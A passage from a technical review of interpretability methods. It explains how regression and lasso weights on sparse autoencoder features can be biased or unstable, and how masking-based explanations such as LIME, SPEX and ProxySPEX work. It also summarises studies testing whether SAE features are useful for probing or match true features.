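and that x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising x₁ alone by 1 lowers F by 1. These are the weights that regression finds with unlimited data:

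| Features in the fit | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Variance of F explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | +0.8 | not included | 46% |
| x₂ only | not included | +1.1 | 86% |
| Both | −1 | +2 | 100% |

With x₁ alone, the weight has the wrong sign. Texts with a high x₁ usually have a high x₂ as well, and x₂ raises the score. The regression credits x₁ with both effects:

fitted weight = own effect + (effect of the omitted feature × its slope on x₁) = −1 + 2 × 0.9 = +0.8

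This is omitted-variable bias. More data of the same kind won't remove it, because +0.8 is the best weight for predicting F from x₁ on that data. But it poorly predicts how F responds when x₁ changes and x₂ stays fixed. In this example, the fitted weight has the wrong sign whenever the correlation is above 0.5.

A method that looked for the best single feature would choose x₂ and give it a weight with the right sign but only slightly more than half the true size. The +0.8 appears when x₂ isn't available, which can easily happen with an SAE because the dictionary may have no feature for x₂, or x₂ may be part of the reconstruction error.

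If both features are available, a sparsity penalty can still distort the sizes. The lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Here, it minimises half the mean squared error plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂|), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For λ below 0.1, the solution is

w₁ = −1 + 10λ

w₂ = 2 − 10λ

At λ = 0.05, the weights are −0.5 and +1.5. At λ = 0.1, x₁ drops out of the list, although its true effect is half the size of x₂'s.

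Fitting both features without a penalty recovers the true weights here because F is exactly linear and contains no noise. With noise, a correlation of 0.9 makes the variance of each estimated weight 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times what it would be for uncorrelated features. At a correlation of 0.99, the factor is about 50. A longer list of features therefore reduces the bias but can make the weights much less certain.

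Researchers can mask each word in a text independently at random, which removes the correlations between words. If the score is roughly additive, leaving one word out of the fit then does not bias the weights of the others. Recorded activations of dictionary features keep whatever correlations the texts produce, so leaving out a feature can bias the remaining weights.

### Near-duplicates and unstable lists

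Dictionaries often contain features that overlap, but two features can be duplicates in several senses. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare features by their directions, how similarly they activate across inputs, and their effects on the output. They prove that the first two measures can disagree completely, even when reconstruction is perfect. Two features can share a direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together.

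A regression on feature activations does not use the features' directions. Suppose that two features always have the same activation, and that each unit of activation adds 3 to the score through the first feature's direction and −1 through the second's. The regression can determine only that the two weights sum to 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all predict perfectly, as do the true weights, (3, −1). An L1 penalty favours the wrong weights, because their absolute values sum to 2, while those of the true weights sum to 4. Removing one feature at a time inside the model would distinguish the true weights from the others.

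When two features are almost interchangeable, the lasso may also select a different one when the data are resampled. Suppose F and both features have a variance of 1, the features have a correlation of 0.99, and each has a covariance of about 0.8 with F. With λ = 0.3, the feature with the higher sample covariance enters first. It then accounts for so much of F that the other gets a weight of zero if its covariance is lower by more than (1 − 0.99) × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.005. With 1,000 examples, sampling error alone produces gaps of about that size. In another sample, the other feature may have the higher covariance and appear in the list instead.

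Chen and colleagues note that the elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights, instead spreads credit across correlated features. This makes the list more stable, but equal credit can also be wrong, as it was with the weights (1, 1) above.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a general version of the problem. If retraining can produce equally good models that rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging over many trained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features.

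Their theorem concerns models that change with retraining. The language model being explained stays fixed, so the effect of removing a feature from it doesn't depend on which examples went into a regression, but the fitted list of features does. If refitting on resampled texts swaps one feature for another, it is safer to report the two features as a group than to treat the chosen one as the model's reason.

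### One concept spread over several features

A dictionary may also have no single feature for the concept that the model uses. In feature splitting, several specific features replace a general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation" feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. The dictionary then has no feature for punctuation in general, which may be the concept the model uses.

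Suppose that a concept raises the score by 3 and is present in 40% of texts, and that the dictionary splits it into four features, each active in a different 10%. A regression with all four gives each of them a weight of +3, which is correct. A regression with only one of them gives it a weight of +2, because the other three are active in some of the texts where it is inactive, which raises the average score of those texts from 0 to 1. That one feature explains only about 17% of the variance in the score, although the concept explains all of it, so a reader could easily conclude that the concept has only a small effect.

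Matching features between dictionaries may not reveal the split either. If a feature is split into four equal pieces, each piece has a similarity of only 0.5 to the original on the activation measure of Suvorikova and colleagues. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that an SAE can split one of the network's features into several and still score well on common evaluations.

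*A is for Absorption* (2024) looks for splitting in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, using the first letter of a word as a known concept. It trains a classifier on one SAE feature, then on two, and so on, and counts a split when adding a feature sharply increases accuracy. The second feature helped a lot for words starting with L but made little difference for N. Splitting was more frequent in sparser SAEs.

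In absorption, a general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a feature for female names that stops responding to "Lily" once another feature specialises in that name. The sparsity penalty encourages this because, if the "Lily" feature's direction also includes the direction for female names, one active feature can reconstruct the input as well as two. *A is for Absorption* found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

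Absorption can produce a misleading sign even when every measurement is right. Suppose any female name raises the score by 2, and the name Lily also lowers it by 0.5. If the "Lily" feature has absorbed the "female names" feature, it carries both effects, so its weight is +1.5. Ablating it would lower the score by 1.5, which matches the weight. But the label "Lily" is misleading, because the effect specific to that name is −0.5. Ablating the "female names" feature on a text about Lily would change nothing, because the feature is already inactive there, and someone might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the gender of the name.

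Adding the missing feature to the regression removes omitted-variable bias but not absorption, because the dictionary itself has combined the two concepts. Fixing absorption requires a different dictionary or a different way of training it. *C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as degrees of the same problem, in which redundant features share one concept, and adds a training penalty against it.

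### The wrong sparsity setting

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its L0, the average number of features active per token. Researchers usually treat this choice as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that the wrong L0 can also change what the features are.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest test had five known features with perpendicular directions and an average of two active at a time. One feature, f₀, tended to be active alongside each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with L0 at 1.8. The SAE's versions of the other four features each picked up a positive component of f₀. When f₀ instead tended to be inactive while the others were active, the component was negative.

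The SAE does this because it improves reconstruction. When too few features can be active at once, one feature can partly reconstruct another that usually accompanies it. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it. Good reconstruction at a low L0 is therefore weak evidence that the features are right.

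Mixed directions can reverse the sign of a direct contribution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a "French poetry" feature might pick up a negative component of "Harry Potter", since the two subjects rarely appear together. Suppose the feature's direction is the French poetry direction minus 0.2 times the Harry Potter direction. If the pure directions would add 0.3 and 2 to some logit, the mixed feature adds 0.3 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.1. The list would show French poetry counting against an answer it supports because the feature is mislabeled, as with absorption.

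An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but did less damage in these tests. In the larger test, many features were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every feature was affected at 5. An SAE that started with too high an L0 and came down to the right value during training recovered the correct features, but one that started too low did not fully recover.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average similarity between the dictionary's directions as a guide, because mixing makes the directions overlap. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers on the features also worked best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Overlap is more useful for ruling out very low settings than for finding the best one, since in one Gemma layer it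 was almost flat over a wide range. There may also be no single best value. At an L0 of 750, some features in another Gemma layer seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

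## Masking experiments on words and other discrete input features

Random masking avoids many of the correlations that distort weights fitted to ordinary text. The researcher chooses which words to mask and records the model's new score each time.

### How LIME fits its weights

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to work with any classifier, because it needs only the model's outputs. For a text, it works as follows:

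1. List the distinct words in the text and mark each one as present.
2. Make thousands of altered copies. For each copy, choose at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score, such as the probability of "positive".
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
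5. Use the lasso to choose K words, then fit their signed weights by weighted least squares.

For text, D is the cosine distance, which depends on the share of words two texts have in common. With σ = 0.25 and a text of ten distinct words, a copy that keeps nine of them gets a weight of 0.96, while a copy that keeps five gets 0.25.

The last step fits the chosen words without a penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that the lasso causes. However, the second step leaves some correlation between words, so omitted-variable bias is still possible. Because LIME first chooses how many words to keep, words tend to disappear together, and the correlation between any two is about 1/3 before weighting.

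Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose important words they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to 10 words per prediction. With explanations of 10 words and 15,000 altered copies of each text, LIME found more than 90% of the words the models used. A simpler procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

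This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words, but the test did not check the signs or sizes of the weights it gave them. The test was also an easy case for masking, because these models treated a text as an unordered set of words and a copy with half its words missing was a normal input. A language model also responds to word order and grammar, which masking can disrupt.

A strongly nonlinear model may have no faithful linear explanation, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the fitted formula predicts the model's outputs on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. A poor fit could also be a reason to use another type of explanation, but they left that to future work.

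### A double negation

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give a sentence that causes trouble for a list of weighted words: "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that give each word a single number attribute positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the combination. In a stylised version, these two words alone determine the score:

| "never" | "fails" | Score |
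|---|---|---|
| present | present | +1 |
| present | masked | −1 |
| masked | present | −1 |
| masked | masked | +1 |

If all four cases count equally, the best additive formula gives both words a weight of zero, because the average score is 0 whether "never" is present or masked, and the same is true of "fails". The formula explains none of the variance in the score, and the lasso would select neither word. In the opposite case, a suppressor variable gets a nonzero weight even though it carries no information about the answer by itself.

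The weights change if the masks usually leave most words in place. Suppose each word stays with probability p, independently of the other. Adding "never" raises the score by 2 if "fails" is present and lowers it by 2 if "fails" is masked. The best weight is the average of these effects:

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

The weight is 0 at p = 0.5, +1.6 at p = 0.9 and −0.8 at p = 0.3, so its sign depends on how heavily the researcher masks the text. LIME counts copies close to the original more heavily, which has a similar effect to raising p, so it would make both weights positive.

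As p approaches 1, each weight approaches +2, which correctly describes the effect of masking one of the two words in the full sentence. But the two weights together predict that masking both would lower the score by 4, whereas the score would actually stay the same.

### Adding interactions between words

The double negation needs only one term, provided that the term can involve two words. Let s be +1 for a word that is present and −1 for a word that is masked. The score is then

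f = s_never × s_fails

SPEX extends this idea to any number of words. It writes the score as a sum over groups of words:

f = Σ_T c_T ∏_{i∈T} s_i

Here T is a group of words, c_T is its coefficient, and the product is +1 if an even number of words in the group are masked and −1 if an odd number are. A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible groups and 2ⁿ possible masks, so the full sum can reproduce every score exactly. The coefficient of a one-word group is half that word's average effect over all masks. A list of weighted words keeps only the one-word groups and a constant.

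The words in a 100-word text can form about 10³⁰ groups, too many to test individually. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few coefficients are large, and they choose masks that let a decoder find the large ones. The masks come from an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages sent over a noisy channel. Changing the mask flips the sign of only some terms, so an influential group leaves a recognisable pattern in the scores, which the decoder uses to identify the group. In the main experiments, each explanation needed about 16,000 to 43,000 model runs, depending on input length.

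Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks:

- 160 film reviews, with words as features and the logit for "positive" as the score. The model was a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify sentiment.
- 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as features.
- 100 questions from DROP, which require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a passage, with words as features.

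Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, answered the questions in HotpotQA and DROP. On these datasets, the score measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer after masking.

To evaluate an explanation, Kang and colleagues compared its predictions f̂ with the model's scores f on 10,000 new random masks per input:

R² = 1 − Σ(f̂ − f)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the average score. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Kang and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but it measures fidelity on masked inputs. These are some of the results:

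| Input | LIME | SPEX |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | 0.55 |

Additive weights explained more than half the variance for reviews of every length, but less than half for every group of questions except the longest HotpotQA inputs. One would expect this if a review's sentiment mostly accumulates word by word, while an answer often depends on several facts together.

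An additive regression that weighted all masks equally did about as well as LIME in nearly every group, so LIME's emphasis on nearby copies seems to have put it at little disadvantage, even though the test masks removed about half of the features. Allowing interactions made much more difference. For the shortest reviews, adding pairs of words to an additive formula raised R² from 0.84 to 0.96, and adding groups of three raised it to 0.99.

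SPEX's explanations fit better but are harder to read. They had an average of 370 terms for reviews of 8 to 15 words, so the explanation was many times longer than the text. For the longest reviews they had about 82 terms, far fewer than the number of words but still a lot to read.

Some interactions are easy to interpret. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three consisted of exactly the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. This agreement makes the explanation plausible, but the evidence that the model depends on these sentences is that its output changes when they are masked.

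### Getting the same fit from fewer queries

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per explanation can take too much compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) matched SPEX's R² with about a tenth as many runs. Their method relies on a pattern they found in 20 examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning. When a group of features had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the smaller groups formed by dropping one feature did too.

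ProxySPEX masks features at random and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's score from the mask. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. ProxySPEX then converts the trees exactly into coefficients for groups of features and keeps the largest coefficients.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX, SPEX and the lasso using the same number of masks for each. For an input with n features, they used 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n log₂ n masks, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for an input of 256 words. The tasks were sentiment analysis, HotpotQA, DROP and MS-COCO. MS-COCO is a set of captioned images, and its features were image patches and caption words. ProxySPEX had a higher R² than the lasso even with few masks, and the gap widened as the number of masks grew. SPEX was competitive with the lasso only at the larger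 numbers of masks.

The lasso's R² levelled off because the lasso has no interaction terms, and more data can only improve the estimates of the weights it does have. If an additive explanation fits poorly after a few thousand masks, running the model on more masked inputs is unlikely to help much.

On sentiment and MS-COCO, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the fit of the full set extracted from the trees. This comparison is with the trees, not the model, so 200 coefficients don't necessarily reproduce the model's scores. Two hundred is tiny compared with the 2²⁵⁶ possible groups in a text of 256 words, but it is 20 times the length of the 10-word lists in the LIME experiment, so an explanation that is sparse in this sense may be far too long to read.

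Butler and colleagues also used each method's explanations to find the set of features, of a given size, whose removal should change the output most. They then removed that set and measured the actual change. Removing the sets chosen using ProxySPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen using the lasso. This is more direct evidence of faithfulness than R², because it tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest have large effects.

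ProxySPEX can fail when an interaction is not accompanied by effects from smaller groups of the same words, as in the stylised double negation. A decision tree splits the data on one word at a time. Splitting on "never" leaves an average score of 0 on both sides, so that first split does not improve the tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do poorly on such functions. The 80% figure suggests that these cases are uncommon in sentiment analysis and captioning, but it comes from only 20 examples.

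### Explanations with a probabilistic guarantee

R² is an average over all masks. A reader told that a review counts as positive because of "superb" and "moving" may have the narrower question of whether it would still count as positive if those words stayed and the rest changed.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study linear explanations that address this question. They code each feature as +1 or −1 and scale the model's output f to lie between −1 and +1. For an input x, an explanation is a list of weights w with at most k nonzero entries, including any constant term. The weighted sum of the features, w·x, must equal the model's output f(x) exactly.

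To assess an explanation, they consider random variants z of the input. Each feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), which is 50% at σ = 0 and about 73% at σ = 1. Here a larger σ keeps the variants closer to the original. The relevance error is

R(w) = E[¼(f(z) − f(x))² | w·z = w·x]

The relevance error averages the squared change in the output over the variants that the explanation can't distinguish from the original. For a classifier with two labels, it is the probability that such a variant gets the other label. In one example, a bank approves a loan and the explanation cites the applicant's income and low debt ratio. A relevance error of 0.02 means that 2% of random applicants who match on both would get a different decision.

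The double negation shows that an explanation can have a low relevance error and still be wrong about what happens without the words it identifies. A weight of ½ on each word gives the correct total of 1 for the full sentence. The total is 1 only when both words are present, and the score is then always +1, so the relevance error is zero. The explanation therefore correctly identifies words that are sufficient for the output. But when both words are masked, the formula gives −1, while the model's score is +1.

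Koriche and colleagues prove that finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. This class combines a search (here, for the best set of features) with a counting problem (here, how often the output stays the same across exponentially many variants). The counting is hard even for a single proposed explanation.

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, study the easier, related problem of finding the smallest set of features that keeps a linear model's decision the same with a given probability. An exact solution is still hard to compute, but an efficient method exists if the user accepts a probability slightly above or below the one requested. The method ranks the features by how strongly they support the decision and adds them in that order, using random samples to estimate the probability.

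Accepting a small chance of error can also make an explanation much shorter. In an example from Subercaseaux and colleagues, a model's input has 1,000 features, all equal to 1. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the model outputs yes if the weighted sum is at least 1,250. Guaranteeing a yes requires fixing 251 features, but fixing only the first gives a yes with a probability of at least 0.999999 when the others are random.

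For neural networks, Koriche and colleagues minimise a quantity that is easier to estimate, the fidelity error:

F(w) = E[¼(w·z − f(z))²]

They prove that

R(w) ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k F(w)

The formula predicts f(x) for every variant with w·z = w·x, so its squared error there equals the squared change in the model's output. These variants have a total probability of at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k), because they include every variant that keeps the values of all the listed features. Dividing by that probability gives the bound.

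With five features, the multiplier is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.9 at σ = 2. The guarantee is therefore most useful for variants close to the original. It also works in only one direction, since a poor fit doesn't rule out a relevant explanation. At σ = 0, the explanation of the double negation has a fidelity error of 0.375 but a relevance error of zero.

The guarantee doesn't cover LIME, which doesn't require the weighted sum to match the model's output. Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with their own methods on 160 predictions by small neural networks, using explanations with five nonzero weights. LIME's sum differed from the model's output every time. Its fidelity error was often lower than their solver's, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. LIME's relevance error was typically about 1.3 times the solver's.

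These datasets were tables of facts about things like loan applicants and houses. The theorem applies to any model with features of this form, including words that are present or masked, but LIME's disadvantage could be much larger or smaller for language models.

### The objection that masked text is unnatural

All these methods rely on the questionable assumption that a model's response to damaged text reveals how it handles intact text. When Kang and colleagues masked a 200-word review at random, they typically replaced about 100 words with placeholders for an unknown word. The model may react to the placeholders or to the broken grammar. In an extreme case, a model could follow one rule for normal text and another for text full of placeholders. An explanation fitted to masked copies could then have an R² close to 1 and still describe the wrong rule.

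One reply is that unnatural combinations are necessary. If two words nearly always occur together, natural text can't show which of them the model uses. Filling the gaps with plausible words makes the text more natural but limits what the test can detect. For example, replacing "superb" with "excellent" might barely change the score of a model that relies heavily on praise, because the test would measure only the effect of choosing "superb" over another word of praise.

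Masking fewer words keeps the copies closer to normal text but makes interactions between words harder to measure. If each word has a 5% chance of being masked, both words in a given pair are masked in only one copy in 400.

Some effects of the damage are easy to detect. If every placeholder lowers the score by 0.1, whatever word it replaces, then every word's weight is 0.1 too high, even for words like "the" that should have almost no effect. Similar positive weights on many such words would be a warning sign. This check would miss more complicated effects, such as a model switching to another rule once enough words are missing.

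Removing whole sentences or documents avoids much of the problem, because the remaining text is often normal. Kang and colleagues report a case that connects the two kinds of test. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The last sentence adds that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. The model answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 trials.

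Using copies of the prompt with individual words masked, SPEX gave negative weights to many words in that last sentence, meaning that they pushed the model away from the correct answer. This was surprising because the sentence offers another reason to leave the lever alone. But when Kang and colleagues deleted the whole sentence, which left a normal prompt, accuracy rose to 20.8%. At least for this sentence in this prompt, the weights estimated from masked text had the right sign for normal text.

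## Prediction and recovery tests of sparse autoencoder features

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check directly whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right features. They have tried two indirect tests. One is to predict something about a text from a few features and compare the results with those of ordinary methods. The other is to train SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known and count how many the SAEs find.

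### Sparse features against ordinary probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. If dictionary features correspond to concepts, a probe trained on a few of them should handle scarce or messy data better than one trained on thousands of raw activation values. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including whether a headline ran on a front page, whether one sentence follows from another and whether a text message is spam.

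Their main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. They built each SAE probe in three steps:

1. Run the model on the training texts and encode the last token's activation vector with the SAE.
2. For each feature, compare its average activation in the "yes" and "no" texts, and keep the k features with the largest differences.
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those k features.

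They used k = 16 for probes that people could read and k = 128 for accuracy. The competing probes used the whole activation vector and included ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. They compared the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

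Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and uses it on new data. They compared the practitioner's results with and without SAE probes among the options. Choosing the method on validation data avoids the bias of trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test result, which would make SAEs look better than they are.

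With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This was not surprising, because an SAE loses some information and a large dataset leaves little need for help. The four harder conditions were meant to give SAEs a better chance:

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
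| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding them |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain from adding them |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No better than logistic regression on average |
| Distribution shift | Altered test texts on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The results for the first three conditions also held on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs.

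Adding methods gives the practitioner more chances to pick one that has overfitted, which could put SAEs at a disadvantage. But the best competitor also outperformed the best SAE probe in a direct comparison. Across eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024, probing performance trended slightly upward, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### A feature that stops working in French

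The distribution-shift results are the most relevant to explanations, because they show how a feature can differ from its label. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature labeled "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

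A list of features for a French text would therefore omit "living room", and a reader might conclude that the model had not recognised the room. A more accurate label, such as "the English phrase 'living room'", would avoid this mistake, but someone labelling the feature from the English data would have had no reason to choose it.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant features caused the drop in AUC on shifted data. For three of the shifted tasks, they took eight features, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and dropped the lowest-ranked features. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. The descriptions were also unreliable. In the living-room task, the lowest-ranked feature was described as being about laboratory equipment, but it had the highest AUC of the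 eight on the French texts.

### How the early successes faded

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a synthetic dataset about bioweapons. Their probes used each feature's highest activation across all tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which an SAE probe performed best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

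The competing probes were still reading only the last token, however. The Anthropic comparison had given them the whole text by taking the maximum of each entry of the activation vector, which works poorly because individual entries usually have no meaning of their own. Kantamneni and colleagues replaced this with a probe that learns which tokens to read:

score = Σₜ aₜ (hₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(hₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(hₛ · q)

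Here hₜ is the activation vector of token t. The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and the learned vector v determines what is read from it. When both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. These rates come from a few dozen tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the first comparison clearly gave SAE probes an advantage that did not come from the features.

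One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the mismatched labels were wrong, such as the one marking "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that ordinary logistic regression flagged the same kinds of error, including the tobacco sentence.

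The single feature still did better than logistic regression on the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA. This is weaker evidence for the feature than it may seem, because with only two possible labels, a classifier is right on those sentences whenever it disagrees with CoLA. All the classifiers had about the same overall accuracy against the vote, so the feature must have done worse than logistic regression on the sentences where the vote agreed with CoLA.

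The other dataset contained texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that mainly responded to full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues also found this flaw in the dataset using logistic regression. They ran the classifier on millions of tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation.

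### What prediction can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that information about the label is present and easy to read, but not that the model uses it. Some of the best features in these experiments had little to do with the task. One feature, described as responding to mathematical and programming notation, had an AUC of about 0.99 on three tasks about news topics. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to text length, which happened to differ between the classes. An explanation citing only this feature could fit the probe's decisions almost perfectly, but it would be a poor guess about how a language model recognises sports news.

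Poor results from SAE probes are weak evidence that the features are unfaithful. Logistic regression on the full activation vector can use everything the SAE captured, plus the reconstruction error. The researcher's category may also not be one of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary of those concepts might need dozens of features to express "front-page headline". Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and suggest testing this where the true features are known.

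*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides such a setting, with large artificial datasets whose features are correlated, hierarchical and in superposition. SAE probes performed poorly there too. A mismatch between human categories and the model's concepts is less likely to explain poor results on artificial data, so the learned dictionaries are probably part of the cause.

In the main reply from researchers who favour SAEs, Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from tasks where someone already knows the concept and wants to detect it or act on it. They see SAEs as a tool for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as a source of bias in a model's outputs. The dataset errors fit this description, because Kantamneni and colleagues found them through SAE features before checking the ordinary probes. An SAE probe can also show several separate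 features, including less important ones, whereas an ordinary probe gives a single direction for the whole task.

This is a good reason to use SAEs for generating hypotheses, which researchers would still have to test by intervening in the model.

### Counting recovered features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial activation vectors built from known features, then compared the learned directions with the true ones. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. The exception was TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input.

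The two percentages can differ so much because explained variance gives more weight to features that are strong or common, while the recovery rate counts every feature equally. An SAE could therefore explain most of the variance by finding a few prominent features, or by combining many wrong directions into a good approximation.

The features in this test were active independently of one another, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder. They also ran the four designs on the more realistic data from SynthSAEBench. There they measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest match in the dictionary, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. These are some of the results:

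| SAE design | Features active per input (k) | Variance explained | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 90% | 0.64 |
| TopK | 100 | 95% | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 89% | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 89% | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 84% | 0.38 |

BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between inputs, JumpReLU gives each feature its own activation threshold, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. TopK at k = 20 and BatchTopK at k = 100 explained almost the same share of variance, but TopK's directions were much closer to the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a more extreme case in SAEs that choose features by matching pursuit, a step-by-step search for the best reconstruction. These SAEs improved reconstruction by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features.

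All these figures depend on the design of the artificial data and on the training settings, including sparsity, which can distort the features. They don't show that an SAE trained on a real language model misses 90% of the model's features.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues needed a comparison that didn't depend on knowing the true features. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside three versions in which part of the SAE stayed random:

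- **Frozen decoder.** The directions that rebuild the activation vector stay at random values, and training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each feature is active.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder stays random, so each feature's activation comes from a random combination of the model's activations. Training adjusts the directions used to rebuild the vector.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Training can adjust both parts, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

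They compared these versions with ordinary SAEs on three tests, including interpretability and probing. In the interpretability test, one language model described a feature based on the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the feature. In the probing test, a classifier used only the most informative feature.

The third test, causal editing, changes facts inside the model. A researcher takes a sentence about Paris and replaces some of the feature activations on the word "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The final score is the average of two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others unchanged.

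The headline results were close. A partly random dictionary scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for an ordinary SAE. But no single random version achieved all three scores. These are the detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

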